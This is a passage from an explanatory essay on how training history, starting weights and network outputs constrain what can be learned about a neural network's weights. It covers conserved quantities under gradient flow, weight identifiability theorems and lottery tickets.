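Researchers also disagree about why in-context learning fades. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, built a simplified model that selects between a predictor that memorises and one that uses the context. According to the summary in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), in-context learning emerges in this model because the network is at first more accurate on rare classes when it uses the context. Memorising overtakes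 using the context once the network has seen enough examples. This explanation doesn't obviously fit Singh and colleagues' first experiments, in which using the context was always enough to get the right answer.

### What the present weights already settle

An obvious reply to Saphra is that a network's output depends only on its input and its present weights, so two networks with identical weights behave identically, whatever their histories. The next step of gradient descent likewise depends only on the present weights, the next batch of data, the current training settings and any running averages of recent gradients. Anyone with all of these could continue the run without knowing how it began.

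Biderman and colleagues don't address this reply. They answer critics who think that engineering is enough, that networks are too complex for theory, that AI systems can do the research, or that safety work can't wait for a theory. Saphra accepts part of the reply. She writes in The Gradient that some claims can be made without observing training, such as that a neuron is active when a certain property is present. She compares these with purposes that were obvious even to ancient people: eyes see, hearts pump blood and "brains are refrigerators". The last is a joke about Aristotle's belief that the brain cooled the blood. But Galen corrected Aristotle in the second century by dissecting animals and experimenting on living ones, without knowing how brains evolved.

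She has a better argument about experiments on finished networks. If switching off a neuron makes a model worse at French, the neuron may be part of how the model handles French, or it may just interact with so many other parts that switching it off disrupts them. She told Quanta Magazine that the training process can help tell these apart, because a structure responsible for an ability should arise together with it. On this view, the training history is extra evidence about the present network, useful when experiments on the final weights leave several explanations open.

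But evidence from timing can be weak. Ge and colleagues found that a large share of Pythia's features began to form around step 1,000. Any ability that appeared at about that time would coincide with thousands of features, most of which would be unrelated to it. Chen and colleagues had to change the training run to show more than a coincidence, and few people can do that with a large model.

Training histories also need interpreting, often with the same tools that give ambiguous results on a finished network. A crosscoder is still a dictionary, so its features can split or absorb one another. The choice of checkpoints matters as well. Stecher and colleagues had none between the start of training and step 1,000, so they could not have seen the sudden weakening and recovery that Ge and colleagues found at step 128. In the character experiments, Singh and colleagues first described the strategy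 that replaced in-context learning as memorising. Two years later, after more work to understand checkpoints they already had, they described it as a hybrid.

A different reply is that the path training takes makes little difference to where it ends up. In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021), Chris Mingard, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Joar Skalse and Ard Louis trained small classifiers many times from different random starting weights. They counted how often training reached each function, treating two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to a fixed set of test examples. They then estimated how likely each function would be if weights were drawn at random and only those that fitted the training data were kept. The two probabilities were strongly correlated across functions. So gradient descent, much like random sampling, seemed to favour the functions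 produced by the largest share of the weights that fit the data.

Some of the experiments on training also support this. ResNet-50 recovered when Ranadive and colleagues removed their penalty, and the benefits of briefly suppressing grammatical attention faded. Saphra herself told Quanta that early events she expected to matter sometimes turn out not to.

But in some cases the path does matter. Saphra and her colleagues fine-tuned text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds and found that the results fell into clusters that handled new examples differently. From the finished models alone, they couldn't tell whether runs in the worse cluster were stuck there or just slower to leave it. In the checkpoints, they saw some runs move on to the better cluster and others settle more firmly into the worse one.

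Mingard and colleagues' result is compatible with this, since it concerns how often training reaches each function, and individual runs can still reach different ones. The result also covers only functions, and many settings of the weights compute the same function with different internal parts. The path could therefore determine the parts even where it hardly affects the function. If many paths do lead to the same function, the history matters less for explaining behaviour, but it is also harder to recover because we can't tell from the function which path the network took.

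### A part's present role and the reason it is there

Much of this disagreement comes from using "function" in two senses, which philosophers of biology have distinguished since the 1970s. Robert Cummins argued that a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the whole system. Larry Wright argued that a part's function is the effect that explains why the part is there, and later philosophers, including Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, tied this to natural selection. Animals have hearts because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive. The heart also makes a sound, which contributes to a doctor's ability to diagnose disease, but the sound doesn't explain why animals have hearts.

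We can ask what a part of a neural network does now, or why training produced or kept it. Saphra makes nearly the same distinction when she says that most of her colleagues study how a model works, while she studies why it works that way. Anyone with the weights can run experiments to investigate what a part does now, although the results may be hard to interpret. Why the part exists depends on what happened during training. In the early layers of ResNet-50, the most selective neurons do little in the trained network, and they are probably there because they helped in the first epoch. The surviving circuits in Singh and colleagues' networks contribute to the final strategy, and earlier in training they also contributed to in-context learning.

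The comparison with natural selection is loose, because gradient descent adjusts one network rather than choosing among many. The nearest equivalent of a selected effect is how a part lowered the loss when training strengthened it. Some parts have no such effect. Training did not build the features that a random starting network already passes on from the text, though they may acquire a role if later layers come to use them. Other parts may be by-products of changes that lowered the loss in some other way.

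This makes the second question harder to answer from the end state than the first, and for some parts it may be impossible. If a computer drew random weights that, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, exactly matched those of a trained network, every part would have the same present role in both networks. Many parts of the trained network would be there because they had lowered the loss, but this would be true of no part of the random one. An investigator with both sets of weights could not tell which network had been trained.

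## How much behaviour alone reveals about the network inside

An investigator who sees only a network's inputs and outputs has to find the weights before asking how they got their values. For many networks with non-linear units, mathematicians have proved that the outputs determine every weight, apart from a few differences that don't affect the outputs. The two-weight network in the first section is a poor guide to these networks because it has no non-linear units, and its behaviour fixes only the product of its weights. However, the proofs assume exact knowledge of the outputs on far more inputs than anyone could try, and networks that produce almost the same outputs can be very different inside.

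### Changes that leave the outputs the same

Take a network with one input x and three hidden units (units between the input and the output) that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1:

f(x) = a₁·tanh(w₁x + b₁) + a₂·tanh(w₂x + b₂) + a₃·tanh(w₃x + b₃).

The constants b₁, b₂ and b₃ are called biases, and they count as weights here. The three terms can come in any order, so there are 3! = 6 ways to number the units. Each unit also has a twin with the opposite signs, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). For example,

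2·tanh(3x + 1) = −2·tanh(−3x − 1).

Each of the three units can have either set of signs, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. With the 6 possible orderings of the units, the network has 6 × 8 = 48 versions that give identical outputs for every input. With 128 hidden units there would be about 10²⁵⁴ versions. They all contain the same numbers in a different order or with different signs, so an investigator who finds one version can work out the others.

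Flipping signs doesn't work for ReLU units, but rescaling does, much as in the two-weight network:

2·ReLU(3x + 1) = 1·ReLU(6x + 2).

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Every ReLU network therefore has infinitely many equivalent versions, and one number per hidden unit can't be recovered from behaviour: the size of its incoming weights relative to its outgoing ones.

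### When the outputs determine the weights

In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant units give the same output for every input, they have the same number of hidden units and the same weights, up to reordering and sign flips. A unit is redundant if its outgoing weights are zero, if its incoming weights are zero (so that it only adds a constant), or if its activation is always equal or opposite to another unit's.

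Charles Fefferman extended this to tanh networks of any depth in 1994. He showed that the outputs determine the number of layers, the number of units in each, and the weights. His conditions exclude special cases, such as weights that are exactly zero or two biases of equal size in one layer. Weights drawn at random almost never break these conditions. In principle, outputs from any small region of inputs are enough, because tanh networks compute such smooth functions that their exact values there fix their values on all other inputs.

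ReLU networks are harder, because a unit that is inactive throughout a region has no effect on the outputs there. In 2020 Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert studied ReLU networks whose layers have at least two units each and never get wider from input to output. They proved that each such architecture has some weight settings that the outputs determine, up to the order and scale of the units. Their proof did not rule out that some exceptional setting gives the same outputs. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) ruled this out and removed the restriction on widening layers, for every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer.

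So the only unavoidable loss is one number per hidden unit. A network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and 10 outputs has 101,770 weights, and for suitable settings of those weights, its outputs determine 101,642 independent quantities.

The paper's title means that most architectures have some identifiable settings, which doesn't imply that most settings are identifiable. Grillo and Montúfar also constructed networks in which no unit can be removed, yet some weights can vary without affecting any output. Changing all the weights of these networks slightly gives more networks of the same kind, so they aren't rare accidents. Sussmann's condition for tanh networks, that no unit is redundant, is therefore not enough to make deep ReLU networks identifiable.

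Freedom of this kind can arise when two units are never active together. Suppose the first layer contains the units h₁ = ReLU(x − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x), and the second layer contains

u = ReLU(1 − 2h₂ + w·h₁).

When x is below 1, h₁ is zero, so w makes no difference. When x is above 1, the sum inside u is negative for any w up to 2, so u is zero. No query could therefore distinguish a w of 1 from a w of 0 or −50. The theorems give no estimate of how common such weights are in trained networks.

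### How bends give away the weights

The outputs of a ReLU network contain so much information because the network's function is made of linear pieces, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. For example, 3·ReLU(2x − 4) is zero up to x = 2 and then rises with a slope of 6. The position of the bend gives the ratio of the bias to the incoming weight, and the change in slope gives the product of the incoming and outgoing weights.

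A first-layer unit with two inputs, such as ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 12), switches on or off along a straight line, here the line through (4, 0) and (0, 3). An investigator who locates the line knows that the two weights and the bias are in the ratio 3 : 4 : −12. The line alone doesn't show on which side the unit is active.

A second-layer unit switches on or off along a bent line. The line changes direction wherever it crosses a first-layer unit's line, because the first-layer unit starts or stops contributing to the second-layer unit there. The sharpness of the bend gives the weight between the two units. When two lines cross and only one bends, the bent line belongs to the deeper unit, so the crossings also show how the units are arranged in layers.

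Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that this works for almost every network in which the lines of connected units cross, and turned it into a procedure that uses only queries. The procedure locates bends along long straight paths through input space, then determines which bends belong to the same unit. It recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four hidden layers very accurately, as well as the second layer of networks with two. Some of these networks were trained to classify handwritten digits and so had 784 inputs, but their hidden layers, apart from the one under study, had only ten units each. In the second layer, the procedure sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights, partly because some lines never crossed.

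The procedure worked on both trained and untrained networks. It recovers the weights a network has at the time of the queries, but doesn't show whether they contain any trace of the starting weights.

### From exact outputs to real queries

The theorems of Sussmann and Fefferman assume that the investigator knows the output for infinitely many inputs. A finite set of queries can miss bends altogether. Compare ReLU(x) with

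ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − ¼) − 2·ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(x − ¾).

The three extra units cancel at every whole number, so an investigator who tries only whole numbers won't find them. At x = ½ the two outputs differ by ¼. A finite number of queries can still be enough if the investigator knows more about the network in advance. Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2022) proved this for networks with one hidden layer of smooth units in *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases*. Their proof requires noise-free outputs, a known number of units, incoming weights that point in random directions, and biases that aren't too large. In the worst case, recovering a network from its outputs belongs to a class of problems that no known method always solves quickly.

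Rounding also destroys information. The value of tanh(10) is less than 1 by about four billionths, and a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers stores it as exactly 1. If a unit's input stays above 10 on every query, the unit is indistinguishable from a constant, although its weights would still affect the output in exact arithmetic. Rolnick and Körding note that their procedure fails if someone adds noise to the outputs.

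Even with perfect arithmetic, a network's outputs may not determine all its weights. If a ReLU unit is never active, or its outgoing weights are zero, the outputs don't determine its incoming weights. If two units have identical incoming weights, the outputs determine only the sum of their outgoing weights. Fefferman could exclude such cases as exceptional, but training may produce them.

The largest recoveries compensate for some of these difficulties by making assumptions about how the network was built and trained. In *Sequencing the Neurome*, Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024) assumed that they knew the architecture, that the starting weights had a standard random spread, and that the network was trained by some form of gradient descent. They then trained a copy to match the network's outputs, choosing queries on which several candidate copies disagreed. They recovered a network with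 1.6 million weights from 5.5 million queries, with no weight off by more than 0.0001, and another with seven layers, counting input and output. The method worked whether the original had trained for 5 passes through its data or 5,000. It sometimes failed when the layers narrowed too quickly or too slowly, and especially when the network narrowed and then widened again.

Today's language models have billions of weights. They also take words as input, so nobody can move an input gradually across a bend in the network's function. In 2024, however, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI language models through the public interface, though only up to a linear transformation. They did not recover the earlier layers, which do most of the computation.

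### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known example of networks that behave alike but differ inside. It uses pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A small neural network draws each picture by computing each point's hue, saturation and brightness from its position and its distance from the centre. A visitor saw fifteen pictures at a time and chose favourites, and the software randomly changed the networks behind them to produce the next fifteen. The networks started small and grew over the generations. Nobody set a target, and visitors could continue from one another's pictures.

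Kumar and colleagues took the evolved networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They rewrote each one, without changing what it computes, as a layered network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Some of these units only pass a number on to the next layer. For each picture, they then took a second network with the same layers and types of unit, but random starting weights, and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture at all 256 × 256 points. Each pair of networks produces pictures that look identical.

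Every hidden unit in networks like these can also be drawn as a picture, by colouring each point according to the unit's activation there. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. The whole network has only 24 different unit pictures, and some correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. The trained network's units show irregular patchworks, and the symmetry appears only at the output.

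The researchers then varied single weights and redrew the picture each time. In the evolved networks, one weight changed the height of the skull's mouth, another made an eye wink, and another swung the apple's stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, varying a weight distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry. In the trained apple network, weights that changed the size of the apple also changed its stem. The researchers chose which examples to print but published the full set.

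"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" calls the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what a single part could, such as the two halves of a face, and entangled because things that could be independent interfere with one another. The paper hypothesises that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce this organisation, perhaps in large language models too.

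Their evidence about language models is much weaker. In all three attempts, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. It may have had separate mechanisms for the two sums, or one mechanism that some words disrupted. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but by the researchers' own argument, correct answers wouldn't show that the fracture was gone.

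### Objections to the comparison

The trained network might be orderly along directions that don't line up with its units. This can't fully explain the asymmetry, because a sum of symmetric pictures is always symmetric, so if every direction in a layer were symmetric, every unit would be too. But a layer may carry both symmetric and asymmetric information. For example, a unit that computes x² + x looks lopsided, although it is the sum of a symmetric part, x², and a left-to-right gradient, x.

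Kumar and colleagues tried to answer this objection in two ways. They redrew the trained network's layers along the directions in which the activations vary most, but the layers looked only slightly more orderly. They also varied the weights along random directions instead of one at a time, and the trained network's picture still lost its structure, while the evolved network's picture changed in coherent ways. Random directions would probably miss a special set of axes, so these tests make a hidden order unlikely but don't rule it out.

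A second objection is that the evolved architecture is strange for gradient descent, because its units use a mixture of functions, including sines and bell curves. The researchers repeated the training with plain ReLU networks and found the same disorder. But the original evolved wiring is also much sparser than the layered version, and when they trained on that wiring directly, all three attempts got stuck and failed to draw the skull.

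Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, had more success with the wiring, which is encoded in weights of 0 and 1. They kept those weights, drew new random values for the others, and retrained. Many of the resulting unit pictures were symmetric, though the network never reached the evolved solution. They also started from an ordinary trained network and repeatedly removed units that nearly duplicated others, retraining each time. This cut 5,477 weights to 343 and left a more regular network. Three standard methods that removed the same number of weights did not make the network more regular. The best number of layers also differed for each picture. Fracture therefore depends on the architecture as well as on gradient descent.

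Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, found another way to reduce it. Two of them, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had worked on the original study. The team repeated the butterfly experiment but added a second network to compress the first one's activations, with a penalty for activations that it compresses badly. Gradient descent then produced more symmetric units on the same architecture. The results varied with the random seed, and the examples they show reproduce the butterfly's body slightly less well.

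Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of discovery explains the difference. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything resembled a skull, and later changes built on it. In an earlier experiment, Brian Woolley and Stanley used the same kind of evolution to aim at a fixed picture, with no people choosing, and got larger and messier networks. This suggests that pursuing a fixed target matters more than the difference between evolution and gradient descent. But Sheppard and colleagues obtained fairly regular units by gradient descent, so an investigator who finds such units can't conclude that the network evolved.

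### Why the skulls don't contradict the theorems

The skull networks share an architecture and draw the same picture with very different weights. They don't contradict the theorems, because they agree only approximately and only at 65,536 points, while the theorems require exact agreement, usually on all inputs. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) relaxes the requirement of agreement on all inputs for ReLU networks that meet a certain condition, but the error still has to be exactly zero over the whole distribution of inputs.

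There are other reasons the theorems don't cover this comparison. Sussmann's and Fefferman's results apply to tanh units and the later results to ReLU units, but the skull networks mix several types. Units that pass a number on unchanged allow the linear mixing described in the first section, which changes the weights but not the output. The evolved network also has many zero weights, a special case that Fefferman excludes. The plain ReLU networks that the researchers trained have a different architecture from the evolved ones, so no theorem implies that their weights should match. Comparing finished pictures loses further information, because a black point looks the same whatever its hue.

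An investigator with unlimited queries could probably tell the two skull networks apart. Both accept any coordinates, so the investigator could query them between the original points or beyond the edge of the picture, where training didn't require them to agree. Even at the original points, their exact outputs will differ slightly. But the theorems don't guarantee that networks with nearly equal outputs have nearly equal weights, and the skull networks are good evidence that they need not.

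*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent under observation but not under intervention. Kumar and colleagues found the differences when they changed weights, which an investigator who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot do.

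## What the trained weights still reveal about the starting weights

Someone who can read every weight of a trained network knows far more than someone who sees only its outputs, but still has to infer the starting weights. Training left no usable trace of the starting value in the one-weight network of the first section, but it does leave one in the two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x.

### A quantity that training leaves unchanged

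Suppose training has ended with a = 3 and b = 2, so the network multiplies every input by 6. The loss depends on the weights only through their product ab. Let L′ be the slope of the loss in that product. A small increase in a raises the product by b times as much, so the slope of the loss in a is bL′, and its slope in b is aL′. In gradient flow, the idealised form of gradient descent in which the steps are infinitely small, the weights change at the rates

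da/dt = −bL′ and db/dt = −aL′.

The rate of change of a² − b² is then

2a·(−bL′) − 2b·(−aL′) = 0.

So a² − b² keeps its starting value throughout training. It equals 9 − 4 = 5 at the end, so the starting weights must lie on the curve a² − b² = 5. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) use the same example in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* and point out that such a curve has two separate branches, one where a is positive and one where it is negative. Gradient flow can't jump between them, so since a is positive at the end, it must have been positive at the start.

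The trained weights don't determine the exact starting point. The points (√5, 0) and (2.5, √1.25) both lie on the curve, because 5 − 0 = 5 and 6.25 − 1.25 = 5. Their products are 0 and about 2.8. Training raises both products to 6, and (3, 2) is the only point on this branch with that product, so both runs end there, as do runs from every other starting point on the branch.

An investigator who knows how the computer chose the starting weights can tell which starting points are more likely. If it drew both weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, (√5, 0) is about 3.5 times as likely as (2.5, √1.25) because it is closer to the origin, but a particular run could still have started at either point.

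Someone who sees only the outputs can't find even the curve, because the outputs reveal ab but not a² − b².

### How the trace fades

Real training differs from gradient flow in several ways, and most of them gradually erase the trace of the starting weights. One is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. Weight decay of strength λ adds −λa to the first rate above and −λb to the second. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* that this multiplies a² − b² by e^(−2λt) over a time t.

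An investigator who knows λ and t can undo this shrinkage by multiplying the final value by e^(2λt). Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) proved in *Transformative or Conservative?* that a similar correction works for conserved quantities in general. But the multiplication also magnifies measurement errors. When 2λt = 5, the factor is about 148. A starting value of 5 has shrunk to 0.034, and an error of 0.01 in measuring the final value becomes an error of about 1.5 in the estimated starting value.

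Steps of a finite size also change a² − b². One step of size η turns a into a − ηbL′ and b into b − ηaL′. After squaring and subtracting, the terms in η cancel but those in η² do not, and the new value is

(a² − b²)(1 − η²L′²).

With the loss (ab − 6)², a step size of 0.01 and a start at (a, b) = (√5, 0), the initial slope of the loss with respect to ab is −12, so the first step multiplies a² − b² by 0.9856. By the end of training, a² − b² has fallen from 5 to about 4.70, and the weights are near (2.97, 2.02) instead of (3, 2).

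In this example the loss levels off at the end of training, so L′ approaches zero and no more information is lost. Information may continue to be lost when training uses small batches of data, because the formula then applies to each batch with that batch's own slope. If the loss is lowest at different products for different batches, these slopes never all reach zero. Marcotte and colleagues proved that the expected error is at most proportional to the sum of the squared step sizes, so halving the step size and doubling the number of steps halves this upper limit.

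Momentum, which makes each step partly repeat the previous one, has a stronger effect. In *Keep the Momentum*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2024) proved that two-layer ReLU networks have no conserved quantities when trained with momentum. Networks without non-linear units usually keep some, but fewer than they have without momentum, and the two-weight network loses its only one. These results concern quantities that stay constant whatever the training data are. An investigator who knows the data could therefore still find some trace of the starting weights, but not with a formula that works for all data.

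Most developers of language models use Adam or a close relative, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. In 2025 Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified version of Adam in which all weights move at the same speed and only the sign of each slope matters. In the two-weight network, this version conserves |a| − |b| instead of a² − b². If it had produced the final weights (3, 2), the starting weights could have been (1, 0) or (2, 1), but not (√5, 0). So an investigator has to know the learning rule before inferring anything about the starting weights from the final ones. In numerical tests on larger two-layer linear networks and on attention layers, the researchers found nothing that this version of Adam conserves.

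### Conserved quantities in larger networks

In a two-layer ReLU network, gradient flow conserves one number for each hidden unit, the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights minus the sum of the squares of its incoming weights. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023) proved in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* that such a network without biases has no other independent conserved quantities. A network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and 10 outputs has 101,632 weights and 128 conserved numbers, or about one for every 800 weights. Even if training followed gradient flow exactly, it would preserve only those 128 numbers in a form that an investigator could read without knowing the data.

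These quantities exist because a ReLU unit can be rescaled without changing the outputs. In the two-weight network, increasing a and reducing b in proportion leaves the loss the same, so the slope in that direction is zero. That slope is a·bL′ − b·aL′, the same difference that cancelled in the derivation above. The relative scale of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights, which can't be determined from the network's outputs, is therefore closely tied to the quantity that stays constant during training.

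Deeper ReLU networks conserve the same kind of quantity for each unit in every hidden layer. Nobody has proved that these are the only conserved quantities, but Marcotte and colleagues' computer calculations found no others in the examples they tried.

Tran and colleagues derived complete lists for the components of recent language models. The table applies their results to one attention head with 128 dimensions. GELU and SiLU are smooth replacements for ReLU, and a SwiGLU layer multiplies two different transformations of its input. Rotary encoding is a common way to include the distance between two words in an attention head's calculations. The router in a mixture-of-experts model selects which of several subnetworks process a word.

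| Component | Independent numbers that gradient flow conserves |
|---|---|
| Layer with GELU or SiLU | None |
| SwiGLU layer | One for each hidden unit |
| Attention head without rotary encoding | 16,512 |
| Attention head with rotary encoding | 8,320 |
| Router | One for each input dimension |

In a model that represents each word with 4,096 numbers, such an attention head has about 2.1 million weights, so the conserved numbers are less than 1 per cent of the total. A GELU layer conserves nothing because rescaling its units changes its outputs. These results are for single components, and the method doesn't yet cover the normalisation layers between them.

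The router's conserved numbers are the most durable. A router scores each subnetwork and converts the scores into shares that add up to one, so raising every score equally has no effect. Each step of gradient descent therefore changes the router's weights for the subnetworks by amounts that add up to zero, and the sum of those weights stays the same, apart from rounding, however large the steps are. The same is true of a final layer that turns scores for possible next words into probabilities, unless the model also uses that layer's weights to represent its input words, as many do. Weight decay still shrinks these sums, and Adam can change them.

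Tran and colleagues tested their predictions on image and language models, with ten random seeds for each setting. The conserved quantities drifted roughly in proportion to the squared step size and the number of steps, as the theory predicts. But the researchers trained these models with gradient descent, using either all the data or a small batch at each step, so the results don't show how well these quantities would be preserved when training with Adam.

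### How long a network remembers its starting scale

Das and colleagues studied how quickly ordinary training erases the overall size of the random starting weights. They trained a small image classifier, ResNet-9, from starting weights of many sizes, the largest 25 times the smallest. For each training method, they measured the gap between the best and worst average test accuracy across these sizes. A large gap means the finished network still depends on the size of its starting weights. The table gives results for batches of 128 images.

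| Training method | Gap in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent with small steps, 300 epochs | 26.5 |
| The same, 5,000 epochs | About 26 |
| Adam | 4.3 |
| AdamW (Adam with weight decay) | 4.7 |
| Muon, a newer optimiser | 4.0 |
| Gradient descent with larger steps and strong weight decay | 0.3 |
| A standard well-tuned recipe | 0.0 |

In the first row, every network classified more than 99.5 per cent of its training images correctly, yet test accuracy ranged from 85.0 per cent for the smallest starting weights to 58.6 per cent for the largest. So a network can fit its training data and still be affected by its starting weights, and training much longer with small steps hardly changes this.

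Das and colleagues argue that the accumulated effect of weight decay and step size matters more than the number of epochs. We can roughly check this using the amount of weight decay, λt in the notation above. The gap was still 17.4 points when λt was about 0.94, and below 1 point when λt was about 4.7. In the two-weight network, these amounts would leave about 15 per cent and 0.008 per cent of a² − b².

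The experiment measures only how the overall size of the starting weights affects accuracy. A gap of zero means that this size no longer affects accuracy, but the final weights may still contain other traces of the start. These networks also use batch normalisation, which largely cancels the effect of a layer's overall scale on its output. Large starting weights probably do harm mainly because each training step turns them through a smaller angle, so a remaining accuracy gap may only reflect slower learning.

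### Running training backwards

With better records, an investigator might try to reverse the training step by step. Gradient descent turns the weights θ into θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L lists the slopes of the loss in every weight. To undo a step, the investigator has to find the θ that satisfies

θ = θ′ + η∇L(θ).

The slopes here are those at the earlier point, which is unknown. If the steps are small enough relative to the loss's curvature, there is only one solution, and repeated substitution will find it. But the slopes also depend on the batch of data used at that step. The investigator needs every batch in the right order, every step size and any other random choices made during training. If training used momentum or Adam, the investigator also needs the final running averages.

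Even complete records may not be enough to recover the starting weights, because training brings different starting points closer together. In the one-weight network, each step multiplied the distance from 6 by 0.8, so going back one step multiplies it by 1.25, and going back fifty multiplies it by about 70,000. The final weight may be rounded by up to 0.00000024 when stored as an ordinary 32-bit number, which becomes an error of about 0.017 in the starting weight after fifty steps back. Over a hundred steps, the error could exceed 1,000, making the estimate useless.

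If the step were half the slope instead of a tenth, the network would reach exactly 6 in one step from any starting weight, and no amount of precision would let us recover that starting weight. The two-weight network has the same problem once it has fully converged. At (3, 2) the slope L′ is zero, so running gradient flow backwards leaves the weights unchanged. A tiny error in the weights would make them move away along the curve, in a direction that depends on the error.

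Training can be reversed exactly if the information that each step would otherwise discard is saved. In 2015 Dougal Maclaurin, David Duvenaud and Ryan Adams did this for gradient descent with momentum, using whole-number arithmetic. With a typical momentum setting of 0.9, the saved record takes about 0.15 bits per weight per step, or some 15,000 bits per weight over 100,000 steps. A weight itself usually occupies 32 bits, so nearly all the information needed to return to the start is in the saved record rather than the finished network.

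Another approach is to predict earlier weights without reversing each step. Jang, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Learning from Oblivion*, fine-tuned networks on smaller and smaller parts of a dataset and trained a predictor to extrapolate the resulting sequence of weights backwards. The predictor needs several saved copies of the network, and it is designed to produce weights that work better, as if they came from training on more data, rather than to recover the random starting weights.

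### Networks whose weights barely move

The starting weights are easiest to recover when training has changed them little. If the two-weight network starts at (a, b) = (10, 0), gradient flow takes it to about (10.02, 0.60), and a changes by only 0.2 per cent. If it starts at (0.1, 0), it ends near (2.451, 2.448), and a grows more than twentyfold. Here a² − b² is still 0.01, but this is now a small difference between two squares of about 6. Rounding the weights to three decimal places could change that difference by half.

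Researchers call the first kind of training lazy and the second feature learning. In lazy training, the hidden activations stay close to what the random starting weights produced, and the network learns mainly by combining them differently. In feature learning, the hidden layers come to represent new properties of the input. Decomposing a lazily trained network would therefore describe much of its starting state, because its parts are largely the original ones. Language models don't seem to be trained lazily, since Ge et al. and Stecher et al. found that feature directions early in training had little in common with the final ones.

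Very wide networks also tend to train lazily, because thousands of weights contribute to each output, so each one needs to move only slightly. Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020) made this visible in *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*. They used a network with two hidden layers of 512 units each and marked the matrix of weights between those layers with a letter "a", setting every weight outside the letter to zero and leaving the random weights inside it unchanged. They then trained the network with gradient descent to recognise 369 kinds of handwritten symbol.

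The letter was still clearly visible after 1,000 epochs, and it had not made the network learn any worse. Most weights had changed very little. Weights that started large tended to grow in the direction of their original sign. In a network with 256 units per layer, the letter faded and then disappeared when training broke down and the loss rose sharply. With this dataset, networks with fewer than about 300 units per layer were liable to break down or learn poorly.

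Jesus and colleagues suggest that gradient descent can find good solutions only near its random starting point. Their evidence comes from small networks with one type of architecture, and the two-weight network shows that training can succeed even when the weights move far from where they started. The letter also makes the starting weights look easier to recover than they are. It is spread over a matrix of 262,144 weights, so a reader can recognise its shape even if training has blurred every individual value. But a reader who didn't know that the letter was originally surrounded by zeros could not work out the exact starting weights from the picture.

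### Winners chosen at the start

The starting weights can affect which parts of a network become important, even when training changes their values. In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained image classifiers, removed the smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their starting values and trained the reduced network again. They often found subnetworks with less than a fifth of the original weights that learned as quickly and as well as the full network. When they gave the same connections new random values, the subnetworks learned more slowly and were less accurate. Frankle and Carbin called the successful combinations of connections and starting values "winning tickets".

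An investigator with only the finished network can find a winning ticket's connections by looking for large weights, but doesn't have the starting values to reset them to. The original signs might be enough, however. Hattie Zhou and colleagues found later in 2019 that subnetworks could still train well when all their weights started at the same size, provided that each kept its original sign. Jesus and colleagues found that large weights tend to keep their sign during training, which suggests that the final signs are a reasonable guess at the original ones.

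How much the original values matter also depends on how the network trains. Zhuang Liu and colleagues found that the original values gave no advantage over new random ones when training used larger steps. In bigger networks, resetting the weights to their starting values didn't work, so Frankle and his colleagues had to reset them to values from early in training. The first steps of training in those networks had determined something that the random weights alone had not.

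Networks that learn modular addition provide a more specific example. To add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, a network can place each number n on a circle at the angle 2πkn/113 and add the angles. The whole number k is called the frequency, and there are 56 usefully different choices. A network that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied used only five. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024), Ding and colleagues found that many frequencies are present in the random starting weights and compete during training until only a few remain. Frequencies with a stronger initial signal and a steeper initial gradient are more likely to survive.

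A simple model shows how a small early lead can become decisive. Suppose a network has two chains of three weights, and

f(x) = (u³ + v³)x,

where u is the value of all three weights in the first chain and v is the value of all three in the second. Under gradient flow, u changes at the rate −u²L′ and v at the rate −v²L′, so 1/u − 1/v stays constant. If u starts at 0.11, v starts at 0.10 and the correct multiple is 6, training ends with u at about 1.78 and v at about 0.68. The first chain supplied 57 per cent of the output at the start and supplies 95 per cent at the end.

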